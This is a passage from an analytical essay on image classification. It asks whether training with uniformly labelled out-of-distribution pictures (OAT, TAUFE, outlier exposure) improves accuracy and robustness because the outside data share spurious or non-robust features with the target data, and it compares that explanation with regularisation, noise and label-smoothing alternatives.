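Combinations of units separate the features better. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues found the combinations that varied most among the training pictures, and people picked out those that responded to something other than the object. The researchers then removed the positive contribution of these combinations to the class score. They measured success as the probability that a real picture of the class gets a higher class probability than a picture showing only the spurious feature. For an adversarially trained network, this figure rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ImageNet accuracy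 fell by only 0.6 points. The network therefore represented many spurious features separately enough to weaken them without losing much accuracy. For a more accurate vision transformer, the same correction raised the figure only from 0.850 to 0.859.

### The same feature on both datasets

A linear classifier applies the same background weight to every picture, whereas a deep network can learn to treat outside pictures differently. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a theorem that shows how much depends on this difference. They consider an ideal network that can represent any function and has unlimited data. Trained with the uniform label, it gives class k the probability

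r(x) · p(k | x) + (1 − r(x)) / c.

Here r(x) is the probability that picture x comes from the target data rather than the outside data, p(k | x) is the probability that x belongs to class k if it comes from the target data, and c is the number of classes.

Suppose that, based on the target data alone, a picture has a 90% probability of being a camel rather than a cow. If the picture could only have come from the target data, r(x) = 1 and the probability stays at 90%. If it could equally well have come from either dataset, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, so the answer is still "camel".

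The formula adds the same amount to every class, so the most probable class stays the same wherever r(x) is above zero. An ideal network therefore becomes less confident about pictures that resemble the outside data but gives the same answer. The uniform label can remove a background from a real network's decisions only because the network has limited data and reuses the same features for different pictures.

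The two datasets are often easy to tell apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network solely to distinguish CIFAR-10 from OpenImages. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, it accepted 0.00% of OpenImages test pictures. A classifier trained on both datasets could therefore easily learn to treat them differently.

In the same experiments, the uniform label hardly changed classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.06% with the label and 95.16% without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 77.19% with the label and 77.16% without it. This agrees with the theorem, but accuracy on test pictures from the same source is weak evidence about which features the networks use.

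The bird-feeder pictures suggest that ordinary networks initially compute many spurious features the same way on both kinds of data, since those networks had not trained on OpenImages as outside data. But training with the uniform label can change this if the network learns to switch off the feeder feature only in outside pictures. It could then still mistake a bee on a feeder for a hummingbird.

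### Park and colleagues' definitions

Park and colleagues define both kinds of feature formally. Their Definition 3.1 calls a feature f undesirable if

E over OOD examples x̃ of [ max over labels y of |Corr(f(x̃), y)| ] ≥ ρ,

where Corr is a measure of correlation and ρ is a threshold. In words, the feature must correlate strongly with at least one of the task's labels on the OOD data. Definition 3.2 calls a feature desirable if it is not undesirable and

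E over labelled examples (x, y) of |Corr(f(x), y)| ≥ ε,

where ε is a second threshold.

The first formula is hard to apply literally because OOD examples have no task label, and because a correlation needs a set of examples in which both quantities vary, not a single example and a fixed label. Park and colleagues also give an informal explanation, which is easier to use. They say that an undesirable feature influences the model's decision even on examples unrelated to the task. In this explanation, y is the model's score for a class.

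The larger problem is that whether a feature is undesirable now depends on the choice of OOD data. If the OOD pictures include llamas, a long neck raises the score for "camel" on them, so the long neck is undesirable by definition. If the OOD pictures show house numbers and the sand feature is never active on them, Definition 3.2 makes sand desirable, because it correlates with "camel" in the labelled data. If they show empty dunes, the same sand feature is undesirable.

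Using these definitions to justify the shared-features assumption is therefore circular. By definition, every undesirable feature occurs in the OOD data, and any feature that influences decisions there cannot be desirable, so the assumption holds for every OOD dataset, including a useless one. The definitions accurately describe the features TAUFE suppresses, but they don't identify which features it should suppress.

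Like TAUFE, the definitions treat a feature as good or bad for all classes, because a strong correlation with any one label is enough. Neuhaus and colleagues describe a network that classifies fountains as fireboats because both have water jets, which are more common in the training pictures of fireboats. Water jets are arguably part of a fountain but not of a fireboat, and Definition 3.1 does not allow a feature to be good for one class and bad for another.

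Neuhaus and colleagues define spurious features without referring to an outside dataset. A feature, such as a bird feeder, is correlated with a class if it often appears in pictures with the class but also appears in pictures without it. The feature is spurious if the classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful if it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class. This definition covers only features that people can recognise in a picture, so it does not extend to non-robust ones. But it turns the first half of the shared-features assumption into a claim that can be false, namely that the OOD dataset contains enough pictures that have the feature but show none of the task's classes.

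Nobody has yet found a way to calculate in advance how well an OOD dataset will work. Park and colleagues suggest that some OOD datasets work better than others because they share more undesirable features with the target data, but they leave a formula for this to future work. Lee and colleagues likewise say it is hard to predict how well their method will work for a particular pair of datasets.

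### How plausible is the assumption for each kind of feature?

The assumption is most plausible for non-robust features. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Naseer and colleagues, who trained a model only on paintings, cartoons or medical pictures to produce small image alterations. These alterations also fooled classifiers when added to ImageNet photographs, so networks respond to similar patterns in very different pictures. OAT-A does not need outside pictures that contain these patterns, because the attack adds them during training. The features in the two datasets still do not match completely. OAT improved robustness less against the CW attack than against PGD, and Lee and colleagues infer that the outside data contain relatively few of the features that the CW attack uses.

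Whether the two datasets share a chance pattern depends on how specific the pattern is. Lee and colleagues assume that undesirable features are widespread because they come from a shortage of training data or from the general biases of image networks. This is reasonable for properties such as brightness, position or the direction an animal faces, which vary in almost any collection of photographs. It is less reasonable for a detail of one training picture, such as a scar on a particular camel. A large network can use such a detail to memorise the picture's label, and outside datasets are unlikely to contain it.

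The choice of outside data matters most for spurious features. A dataset of house numbers contains no deserts, for example, and a very large general dataset may contain few examples of a particular cue. Neuhaus and colleagues found so few hummingbird feeders among the 9 million pictures in OpenImages that they also had to search Flickr. Many of the "hummingbird" pictures they found in OpenImages showed red flowers instead.

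The two conditions on the data are also hard to satisfy together here, because pictures with the right background often show related objects. A search for deserts, for example, will return llamas and horses as well as empty dunes. Some of the feeder pictures contained bees, which are an ImageNet class, so those pictures would not qualify as OOD data for an ImageNet classifier.

Outside data can help when they do contain the cue. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A vision transformer pretrained on it reached 0.917 on Neuhaus and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.850 for one trained on the 1,000 classes alone. However, the additional pictures had their own labels and were far more numerous, so the comparison does not show that giving them a uniform label would have had the same effect.

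## Do the measured gains show that the features are shared?

Lee and colleagues conclude that "a common undesirable feature space exists among diverse datasets", but their evidence for this is indirect. Training on out-of-distribution images made classifiers more accurate or more robust. Shared features would explain these gains, but so would several other mechanisms. Research on adversarial attacks offers more direct evidence, because an attacker can learn a misleading pattern from one kind of image and try it on another.

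### Attacks learned from paintings and X-rays

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators, which are networks that slightly alter a picture. Each generator learned to change a fixed classifier's prediction without changing any colour value by more than a set limit. The researchers trained the generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays. They then used them to alter ImageNet photographs and measured the fooling rate, the share of photographs whose predicted class changed.

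Their headline fooling rate of about 99% comes from tests in which the fixed classifier had learned from ImageNet. With VGG-16 as the fixed classifier and the change to each pixel limited to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the generator trained on paintings reached 98.97% against VGG-19, a closely related network, and the one trained on ImageNet photographs reached 99.44%. Against ResNet-152, which has a different design, the rates were 47.90% for paintings, 58.18% for comics and 52.64% for ImageNet. The network under attack therefore affected the fooling rate far more than the pictures used to train the generator.

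The high rates in these tests show that patterns learned on paintings can also exploit a classifier's weaknesses on photographs. They don't show that paintings and photographs lead networks to rely on the same features, because the generator could learn about ImageNet through the classifier. The tests do resemble OAT-A, which attacks outside pictures using the classifier it is training.

A stricter test replaced the ImageNet classifier with ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table gives the fooling rates on ImageNet photographs, in per cent, again with a limit of 10.

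| Alteration | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.59 | 18.06 | 17.05 |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81 | 22.00 | 20.53 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12 | 31.52 | 29.00 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47 | 33.69 | 31.81 |

Random noise changes many predictions, so only the excess over noise is evidence of transfer. When the pictures were X-rays and the fixed classifier was trained on X-rays, the excess was 17 points on VGG-19 but less than 4 on the other two networks. It grew to between 15 and 27 points with a limit of 32, four times the limit in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR experiments. Similar architecture doesn't explain the transfer, since ChexNet is a DenseNet-121 and the ImageNet DenseNet-121 was the hardest network to fool. But developers often start medical networks from ImageNet weights, and if ChexNet began that way, it was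 not fully independent of the ImageNet networks.

The attacks seem to act on non-robust features. In another experiment, with a perturbation limit of 16, a generator trained on comics fooled four ordinary networks on at least 98.7% of photographs, but three adversarially trained networks on only 23% to 47%. Naseer and colleagues infer that ordinary and adversarially trained networks rely on different features.

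This is good evidence that very different kinds of picture share some non-robust features. It doesn't show that these features have the same distribution in both datasets, which Lee and colleagues assume in their proofs. It also isn't evidence about whether backgrounds, such as the camel's desert, are shared, because changing each colour value by 10 can't turn a grassy background into a desert.

### Which outside pictures helped robustness?

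If shared features cause the gains, outside datasets that share more of them should help more. Lee and colleagues compared several datasets in adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attacks used 20 steps.

| Task | Outside data | Unaltered pictures | Under PGD | Under CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.48 | 50.41 | 51.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 86.16 | 53.70 | 52.21 |
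| CIFAR-10 | *Simpsons* characters | 86.79 | 53.88 | 52.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion products | 85.84 | 53.27 | 51.70 |
| ImageNet subset | None | 82.80 | 49.00 | 48.91 |
| ImageNet subset | Scenes (Places365) | 82.37 | 59.86 | 56.23 |
| ImageNet subset | Objects without backgrounds (VisDA-17) | 82.46 | 55.34 | 53.80 |

Every outside dataset improved robustness to both attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The two datasets without backgrounds, fashion products and VisDA-17, helped least. Lee and colleagues suggest that non-robust features arise from the visual complexity of natural pictures, which plain pictures lack. The 4.5-point gap under PGD on ImageNet fits this well. But on CIFAR-10, the fashion pictures trailed the house numbers by only 0.4 points. The datasets also differ in subject and style.

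None of these datasets was chosen as a control that clearly lacked the features in question. The patch-pasting method CutMix can partly serve as one because it uses no outside pictures. With 100-step attacks, it raised CIFAR-10 robustness from 49.92% to 53.39% under PGD and from 50.80% to 52.35% under CW. These gains are at least as large as those from house numbers, cartoons or fashion products. A gain of three points under PGD is therefore weak evidence that two datasets share features.

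### Why PGD and CW disagree

With 80 Million Tiny Images as the outside data, the gain in robust accuracy depended heavily on the attack. Lee and colleagues tried five values of α, the weight of the outside data, from 1 to 5. As α increased, robust accuracy under PGD rose steadily from 57.45% to 59.48%, while under CW it fell steadily from 52.65% to 51.24%, barely above the 51.11% of a network trained without outside data.

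Their explanation is again that the outside pictures contain few of the features CW uses, because CW selects more precisely which features to change. They see a trade-off between an attack's strength and how well the patterns it uses transfer between datasets.

The explanation accounts for a small gain under CW, but it doesn't fully explain the decline. If the outside pictures merely lacked the relevant features, giving them more weight would not affect those features. Something else would then have to be reducing robustness, perhaps the loss of robust features that Lee and colleagues' third theorem predicts when the outside data have too much influence.

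The difference might also come from the attacks' loss functions. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, whose derivative with respect to the score of a wrong class is the probability of that class. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 50%. If one wrong class has the other 50%, PGD pushes the picture towards that class. If nine wrong classes share it equally, PGD pushes towards all nine, which changes the decision less efficiently. CW always pushes towards the wrong class with the highest score.

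Training with the uniform label may teach a network to spread its probabilities in this way, which would make PGD less effective even if the network still used every non-robust feature. CutMix, which also trains on mixed labels, likewise improved robustness to PGD more than to CW. This explanation is a conjecture, and the gains under AutoAttack show that part of OAT's improvement is real. But Lee and colleagues compared the smaller outside datasets using only PGD and CW, so it is unclear how much of the gains from those datasets would remain under a stronger test.

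### Which outside pictures helped accuracy?

In standard training with 2,500 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, OAT gained 3.1 points with house numbers, 4.6 with *Simpsons* characters and 7.0 with 80 Million Tiny Images. Lee and colleagues take the larger gains from more similar datasets as support for their theory. But the tiny images were also far more numerous, since OAT used five million of them. On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, the *Simpsons* characters did better than the tiny images (27.04% against 26.13%), although photographs from the web surely resemble CIFAR-100 more closely.

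Park and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same number of pictures from each outside dataset. They compared LSUN scenes with house numbers as the outside data for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at five training set sizes each. LSUN gave higher accuracy in all ten comparisons under both TAUFE and OAT, and its lead under TAUFE ranged from 0.07 to 0.96 points. They attribute this to LSUN's greater similarity to the CIFAR pictures, which would mean more shared undesirable features.

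This consistent order is the best indirect evidence in either paper that the content of the outside pictures matters. It doesn't show which part of the content matters, because Park and colleagues did not measure how many features the datasets share. LSUN pictures are also more varied than close-ups of digits, and variety might help for other reasons.

The ranking was less consistent on ImageNet-10. With TAUFE, Places365 helped more than the other 990 ImageNet classes when there were few labelled pictures, and less when there were many. Park and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet pictures have more diverse backgrounds, so their benefit takes longer to level off. But with OAT on the full training set at the larger picture size, Places365 beat the ImageNet classes by 1.1 points. The number of features two datasets share can't depend on the training method, so sharing alone doesn't explain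 the ranking.

ImageNet beat Places365 in all 18 comparisons on drawing boxes around birds and cars. Park and colleagues again point to ImageNet's variety as an explanation. If the main benefit were to stop the network from using backgrounds, we might have expected Places365, which consists entirely of scenes, to do better.

Their results on robustness are also hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues'. TAUFE with house numbers raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 44.26% to 44.37%, while OAT gained 3.3 points with the same outside dataset. TAUFE gained 1.2 points with LSUN. The two groups used different methods and training settings, but if CIFAR-10 and house numbers share many non-robust features, it is surprising that TAUFE removed so few of them.

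### The same test in two papers

Both groups trained ResNet-18 on 2,500 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, along with house-number pictures given the uniform label. Lee and colleagues report an increase from 65.44% to 68.56% (3.1 points), and Park and colleagues report an increase from 72.94% to 73.24% (0.3 points).

Park and colleagues used only 2,500 pictures of house numbers, while Lee and colleagues describe no such limit. A network can memorise a smaller set of outside pictures more easily, instead of changing how it uses its features.

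The other difference is the baseline, which was 7.5 points higher in Park and colleagues' experiment. They trained for about twice as many steps, with smaller batches and a weight decay two and a half times as strong. Their baseline slightly exceeded Lee and colleagues' best OAT result on this task, 72.49%. The groups may have drawn different samples of 2,500 pictures, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a different training recipe seems able to match OAT's gain here, so part of OAT's benefit with few labels may come from making up for weak regularisation.

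### Regularisation without shared features

Regularisation is anything in training that keeps a network from fitting its training set too closely. Removing shared features is one form of it, but outside data could also regularise a network without acting on any particular feature. In Sinz and colleagues' linear analysis, a Universum that varies equally in every direction does this, because it only strengthens the ordinary penalty on the weights.

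In Lee and colleagues' theory, OOD data supply extra examples of non-robust features, so the benefit should shrink as a network gets more pictures of the task's own classes, which supply the same features. They added growing numbers of pictures with guessed labels and found, to their surprise, that OAT still improved robustness when there were many. They suggest that some of the guessed labels were wrong and that OAT kept the network from memorising them, which would be general regularisation rather than an effect of shared features.

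Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, studied how outside pictures affect training when some labels are wrong. Their method, ODNL, assigns each outside picture a random label from the task's classes and changes it at random in every pass through the data. An empty dune might be labelled a camel in one pass and a cow in the next. The network can never learn these labels, and Wei and colleagues argue that trying to learn them uses up capacity that would otherwise go into memorising wrong labels in the training set. They also argue that the randomness steers training towards flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

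On average, ODNL has the same objective as the uniform label. If the network gives class j the probability p_j, a random label costs −log p_j, and the average over all c labels is

−(1/c) Σ_j log p_j,

which is exactly the uniform-label loss. The average gradient is therefore also the same, and so is the average pressure against any shared feature. Only the randomness differs.

With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, ordinary training reached 77.87% accuracy, the uniform label 78.12% and ODNL 86.29%. Pressure against shared features can't explain ODNL's lead of about eight points over the uniform label, since both methods apply it equally. Wei and colleagues tuned the weight of the outside data for ODNL, which may have widened the gap somewhat.

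The uniform label barely helped here, which also casts doubt on Lee and colleagues' suggestion that OAT prevents the memorisation of wrong labels. In Lee and colleagues' test with random labels, each batch contained fewer labelled pictures, which may have contributed to the effect, whereas Wei and colleagues kept the full 128. The settings also differ in other ways, and guessed labels are wrong more systematically than random ones.

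ODNL shows that outside pictures can raise accuracy a great deal through a mechanism that doesn't require shared features. It doesn't explain OAT's gains, though, because OAT doesn't use random labels. OAT also improves accuracy when the training labels are correct. In that setting, Wei and colleagues found that a large outside dataset with fixed random labels did no harm, but they report no gain.

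ODNL's accuracy depended little on the choice of pictures. Subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-100 pictures all gave about 81.6%, regardless of how many classes they covered. In another comparison, pictures of pure noise gave 80.24% and real pictures gave 82.03%. Ordinary training gave about 78% in the paper's other tests with these labels, so noise provided roughly half the gain.

### Rebalancing the classes

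Outside data can also correct a training set in which some classes are much rarer than others. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Sampling*, again gave random labels to outside pictures, but drew the labels of rare classes more often. If class j makes up a share β_j of the training set, they draw its label with probability

(a − β_j) / (c·a − 1),

where c is the number of classes and a sets how strongly the method favours rare classes. With 90% cows, 10% camels and a = 1, an outside picture gets the label "camel" with probability 0.9. As a grows, the two probabilities approach one half.

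On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest, the method raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 71.61% to 77.62%. With a = 5, which makes the ten labels almost equally likely, accuracy was 75.16%. Nearly uniform random labels thus provided more than half the gain, and favouring rare classes provided the rest.

The choice of labels could also lower accuracy. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary training when Wei and colleagues drew the random labels in proportion to the original class sizes, and when they used a distribution that very strongly favoured the rarest classes. Features shared between the pictures can't explain these differences, because the outside pictures were the same throughout.

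Rebalancing can't explain the gains of OAT and TAUFE on the ordinary CIFAR datasets, whose classes are equal in size. In other applications, classes are usually unequal in size, and rebalancing could improve results by changing how often the network predicts rare classes. Developers would therefore need to compare either method with ordinary rebalancing before attributing an improvement to the removal of features.

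### Gains from pure noise

Random noise images should be a good control, because they contain no animals, objects or scenes. Zada, Benou and Irani (2021), in *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, drew every pixel independently from a normal distribution with the average colour and spread of the training set. They gave these images class labels, with more images for rare classes. On a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.6%.

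Some of that gain comes from repeating the real images of rare classes, which the method also does. On the 20 smallest classes in a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, the full method scored 13.9 points higher than ordinary training, but only 4.3 points higher than a method that repeats images without adding noise.

Their results on the full, balanced datasets are more relevant to OAT. Adding one noise picture for every four real ones, spread equally over the classes, raised accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, on top of a strong method for varying the training pictures. OAT, using five million photographs, gained 0.7 and 1.4 points on the same datasets. The networks and training methods differ, but gains of this size don't require outside pictures with recognisable content. A replication for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022, *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue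 of Insufficient Data*, supports the finding that noise can help on balanced data.

Zada and colleagues explain the benefit without assuming shared features. Noise images make the gradients of rare classes larger and more variable in direction, which discourages overfitting. Because noise images carry no information except their labels, the network may also learn from them how common each class should be. Only the first explanation can apply to balanced data.

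Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses by their mean and spread in the current batch. Noise distorts these statistics, so Zada and colleagues normalised the noise and the real pictures separately. With ordinary batch normalisation, accuracy on the unequal CIFAR-10 was 3.2 points lower. This may be why random pixels looked useless in some earlier work, though it can't explain why they barely helped Weston and colleagues' support vector machine, which doesn't use batch normalisation.

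Noise isn't a perfect control either. Convolutional networks respond to fine, high-frequency patterns that people hardly notice, and random pixels contain many of these patterns. Noise images may therefore share some non-robust features with photographs, though they could hardly share a background such as a desert. If they do share some non-robust features, a gain from noise is compatible with the shared-features explanation.

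Real pictures also worked better than noise in both ODNL and Open-sampling, so something about natural pictures matters. Shared features are one possible explanation. Another is that networks quickly learn to recognise noise, as Hendrycks and colleagues found, and the noise then has little effect on how they treat photographs.

### Label smoothing

Park and colleagues point out that the uniform label is closely related to label smoothing, a technique that mixes each true label with the uniform label. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, a picture of a camel gets a target of 0.91 for "camel" and 0.01 for every other class. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence and often improves accuracy without any outside data. OAT might improve accuracy in much the same way, since half the pictures in each batch have a completely uniform target.

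Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. Mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels, so it also softens the targets. If OAT worked only by softening targets, it should add little to Mixup. But Lee and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100, OAT lowered the error by 0.8 points without Mixup and by 1.0 with it. On CIFAR-10, the reduction was 0.7 points without Mixup and 0.2 with it.

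TAUFE's gains are even harder to explain by label smoothing, because TAUFE assigns no labels to the out-of-distribution images and also improved bounding-box prediction, which involves no class probabilities. But its penalty could still have a general regularising effect by discouraging large feature values on all images, whatever the features represent.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be partly true. They do make different predictions about what happens when developers change one part of the experiment.

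| Change to the experiment | If shared features cause the gain | If general regularisation causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the outside pictures with an equal number of noise pictures | Most of the gain disappears, except for features that noise also contains | Much of the gain remains |
| Tune weight decay and data augmentation before adding outside pictures | Outside pictures still help | The gain shrinks |
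| Replace the uniform label with a new random label in each pass | The gain stays about the same | The gain may change considerably |
| Use outside pictures with and without a known cue | Only pictures with the cue reduce reliance on it | Both kinds have about the same effect |

The last change would be the most informative because it tests a particular feature. In their main experiments, neither Lee and colleagues nor Park and colleagues measure whether the network stops using a specific spurious feature, and neither group reports worst-group accuracy.

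Waterbirds would suit such a test because it has few training pictures of waterbirds on land. Developers could use OAT or TAUFE to train one network with pictures of lakes and forests without birds as the out-of-distribution data, a second with the same number of pictures of house numbers, and a third with noise. If the method removes the background feature, worst-group accuracy should rise much more with the landscapes than with the other two. If all three networks improve equally, general regularisation is the better explanation.

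If the method failed, the network's responses to the empty landscapes would help explain why. Ming and colleagues' results show that the background feature is active on such pictures before training with the uniform label. Suppose that after this training the network gives both classes equal probability on empty lakes but still mistakes waterbirds on land for landbirds. The datasets would then share the background feature, but the network would have learned to treat the out-of-distribution pictures separately. This would be evidence against the method, but not against the claim that the datasets share the feature. Average accuracy can't show which of the two is wrong.

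## When does the assumption fail, and what happens then?

The shared-features assumption fails when the outside pictures contain desirable features or lack the undesirable ones. Even with suitable pictures, the method can fail if the classifier has too few desirable features to rely on instead, or if the network learns to treat outside pictures separately. Some of these failures only waste the outside data, while others lower accuracy, sometimes on the unusual pictures of the task's own classes that the method is meant to help with.

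### Desirable features in the outside data

Lee and Lee (2022), who also worked on OAT, compared two ways of labeling the same outside pictures during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*. They used either the uniform label or the true labels from the pictures' own dataset, such as the digit in a picture of a house number. With true labels, the network has a second final layer for the outside classes but shares its earlier layers between the two tasks, so it can learn useful features from the outside data, whereas the uniform label can only suppress features.

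The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. Without outside data, it was 48.53%.

| Outside data | True labels | Uniform label |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 47.44 | 48.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.48 | 49.89 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 48.88 | 49.24 |
| ImageNet | 50.33 | 49.81 |

The uniform label did better with house numbers, CIFAR-100 and Places365, but worse with ImageNet. Lee and Lee conclude that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many robust features, which still indicate the class after an attack. True labels let the network learn from these features, and the uniform label prevents this.

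ImageNet contains CIFAR-10's classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so it isn't strictly OOD data. The uniform label trains the network to be undecided about these dogs, while the labelled half of each batch trains it to recognise dogs. Robust accuracy was still 1.3 points higher than without outside data. Suppressing non-robust features apparently raised it more than suppressing desirable features lowered it.

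CIFAR-100 fits this account less well. Its wolves and pickup trucks look much like CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks, yet the uniform label gave its largest gain there and the true labels gave none. On ImageNet, the difference between the two kinds of label is only half a point, so chance variation between training runs could explain part of it.

Zhang and LeCun's experiment with STL-10 is a clearer case of harm. Giving the uniform label to the outside pictures, which may have included the task's own classes, raised the error by more than five points. The experiment used ordinary training, where removing non-robust features helps the network less.

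### Outside data without the undesirable features

If an undesirable feature never occurs in the outside pictures, training on them has nothing to correct and should leave the classifier unchanged. Lee and colleagues found roughly this in standard training on all of CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 94.46% without outside data, 94.45% with house numbers and 94.43% with *Simpsons* characters.

Adding images of house numbers also brought no gain in Lee and Lee's test under AutoAttack, where robust accuracy stayed at 48.53%. In the OAT experiments, the same dataset had raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points under PGD and 1.1 under CW. The networks and batch sizes differed, but much of the earlier gain may have appeared because PGD and CW are weaker attacks.

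Outside data can also make the classifier worse. VisDA-17 shows objects without backgrounds, so a network can't learn to ignore scenery from it. When Lee and colleagues used it with 100 labelled pictures from their ten-class ImageNet subset, at 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy fell from 37.90% to 36.21%. Scenes from Places365 raised accuracy to 41.84% under the same conditions, so the content of the outside pictures mattered.

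The missing backgrounds explain why VisDA-17 didn't help, but not why it did harm. One possible reason is that outside pictures took up half of each batch, so over the 200 training steps the network processed each labelled picture about 100 times instead of 200. Only useful outside pictures can make up for this loss. Another possible reason is that the two datasets share some desirable features, since VisDA-17 includes trucks and one of the ten ImageNet classes is the garbage truck.

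The harm did not occur at 160 × 160 pixels, where VisDA-17 raised accuracy from 33.36% to 35.93%. Lee and colleagues also changed the network and doubled the number of steps, so picture size may not explain the difference. With only 100 labelled pictures, the 1.7-point loss could be partly chance. With the full training set, VisDA-17 made little difference at either size. In adversarial training, however, it raised robustness by several points, so it seems to contain non-robust features. A dataset can therefore contain the undesirable features that matter in one kind of training but not those that matter in another.

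The missing feature is easier to identify in detection experiments. In *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, Regmi (2024) applied outlier exposure, which has nearly the same loss as OAT, with photographs of cars as the outside data. The two tasks were telling waterbirds from landbirds and classifying hair colour in portraits. Regmi set the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary pictures and measured how many misleading ones the network also accepted as ordinary.

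In the bird task, the misleading pictures were landscapes, and the share of them that the model accepted fell from 60.4% after ordinary training to 33.3%. In the hair-colour task, they were pictures of bald men, and the share rose from 56.0% to 100%. The 100% figure may exaggerate the damage because it depends on a single threshold, but the probability that the model was more confident about a random ordinary portrait than about a random picture of a bald man also fell, from 82.5% to 70.2%.

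In the portraits, the spurious feature is a man's face, because most of the grey-haired people in the training set are men. In a similar test, Ming and colleagues found that an ordinary network classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired. Photographs of cars often include scenery but rarely a close-up of a face, so the outside data could correct the response to landscapes but not the response to men. However, the experiment measures confidence on pictures outside the classes, not whether the network still uses the spurious feature on ordinary portraits.

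### Too few desirable features

Removing the background helps only if the classifier can use something else. Suppose the pictures are so blurred that the animal's shape indicates the right class only 70% of the time, while the background does so 90% of the time. A classifier that relies on the background is right on 90% of test pictures from the same source, and removing the background lowers its accuracy to 70%. On pictures whose background is unrelated to the class, the same change would raise accuracy from 50% to 70%, but an ordinary test set contains few of those.

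Lee and colleagues found a possible case of this with a second ImageNet subset, whose ten classes were all dog breeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Picture size | Labelled pictures | Ordinary | OAT, other ImageNet classes | OAT, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 100 | 19.42 | 22.74 | 22.36 |
| 64 × 64 | 2,500 | 57.12 | 58.14 | 57.15 |
| 64 × 64 | All | 75.77 | 75.17 | 75.63 |
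| 160 × 160 | 100 | 20.03 | 23.64 | 23.09 |
| 160 × 160 | 2,500 | 64.82 | 70.39 | 69.90 |
| 160 × 160 | All | 81.22 | 83.16 | 83.04 |

OAT helped everywhere except on small pictures with the full training set. Lee and colleagues suggest that shrinking the pictures destroyed much of the detail that separates the breeds. The network then underfit because it had too few useful features, and OAT helps only with overfitting, where a network learns too many accidental features. With fewer labelled pictures, more chance patterns fit the training set, and OAT helped again.

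The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Lee and colleagues give only test accuracy for the dogs. Training accuracy would be a more direct test, since an underfitting network also makes many errors on its training set.

Shared dog features can't be the main reason the other ImageNet classes brought no gain on the small pictures. Those classes include many more dog breeds, so training on them with the uniform label might have weakened features such as ear shape and coat. But Places365, which consists of scenes, brought no gain on the small pictures either, and on the larger pictures the other ImageNet classes did slightly better than the scenes.

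In adversarial training on the small dog pictures, OAT with the other ImageNet classes as outside data raised accuracy under PGD from 16.18% to 22.09% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 53.64% to 48.24%. With Places365 as outside data, the rise was similar and the fall was 3.2 points. On the first ImageNet subset, whose classes are easier to tell apart, OAT lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than one point. Non-robust features seem to be harder to replace when the classes differ only in fine detail.

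### When the network tells the datasets apart

The outside pictures can show exactly the right backgrounds and still fail to change how the classifier treats the labelled ones. In their work on Open-sampling, Wei and colleagues prove a precise version of this for an ideal classifier, which always picks the most probable class. Adding outside pictures to the training data with labels drawn uniformly at random does not change its answers.

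This is because, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, the outside pictures add equally to the probability of every class. The result also applies to OAT, because random labels and the uniform label have the same average loss.

Wei and colleagues also assume that no picture could come from both datasets. Under this assumption, both the ideal classifier's predicted classes and its probabilities stay the same on the target data.

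The theorem implies that uniformly labelled outside pictures do no harm, which suits Wei and colleagues because they want to rebalance the classes. It is a problem for anyone who wants to remove the influence of a background, because pictures that can't change any answer on the target data can't correct a wrong one. As long as sand predicts "camel" in the training data and the animal's shape leaves some doubt, the ideal classifier keeps using sand.

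A flexible network could behave in the same way with a single extra unit. Suppose all the outside pictures have some visual mark, such as traces of a particular method of compression. Let g be 1 when the mark is present and 0 otherwise, and let a unit compute

max(0, sand − 10g).

For an outside picture of a dune with a sand value of 2, the unit outputs 0. For a new, unmarked photograph of a cow on a beach, it outputs 2 and pushes the prediction towards "camel" as before. The unit satisfies OAT's uniform label and TAUFE's penalty perfectly, but the classifier is no less dependent on sand.

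Real networks don't fully match the ideal classifier. An ideal classifier's predictions on the target data would not depend on the labels of the outside pictures, as long as no picture could come from both datasets. But when Wei and colleagues gave every outside picture the label of one rare class, accuracy on the test set fell. Training on outside pictures therefore affects predictions on other pictures, though not necessarily through shared features. The network could have become more likely to predict that class for any picture.

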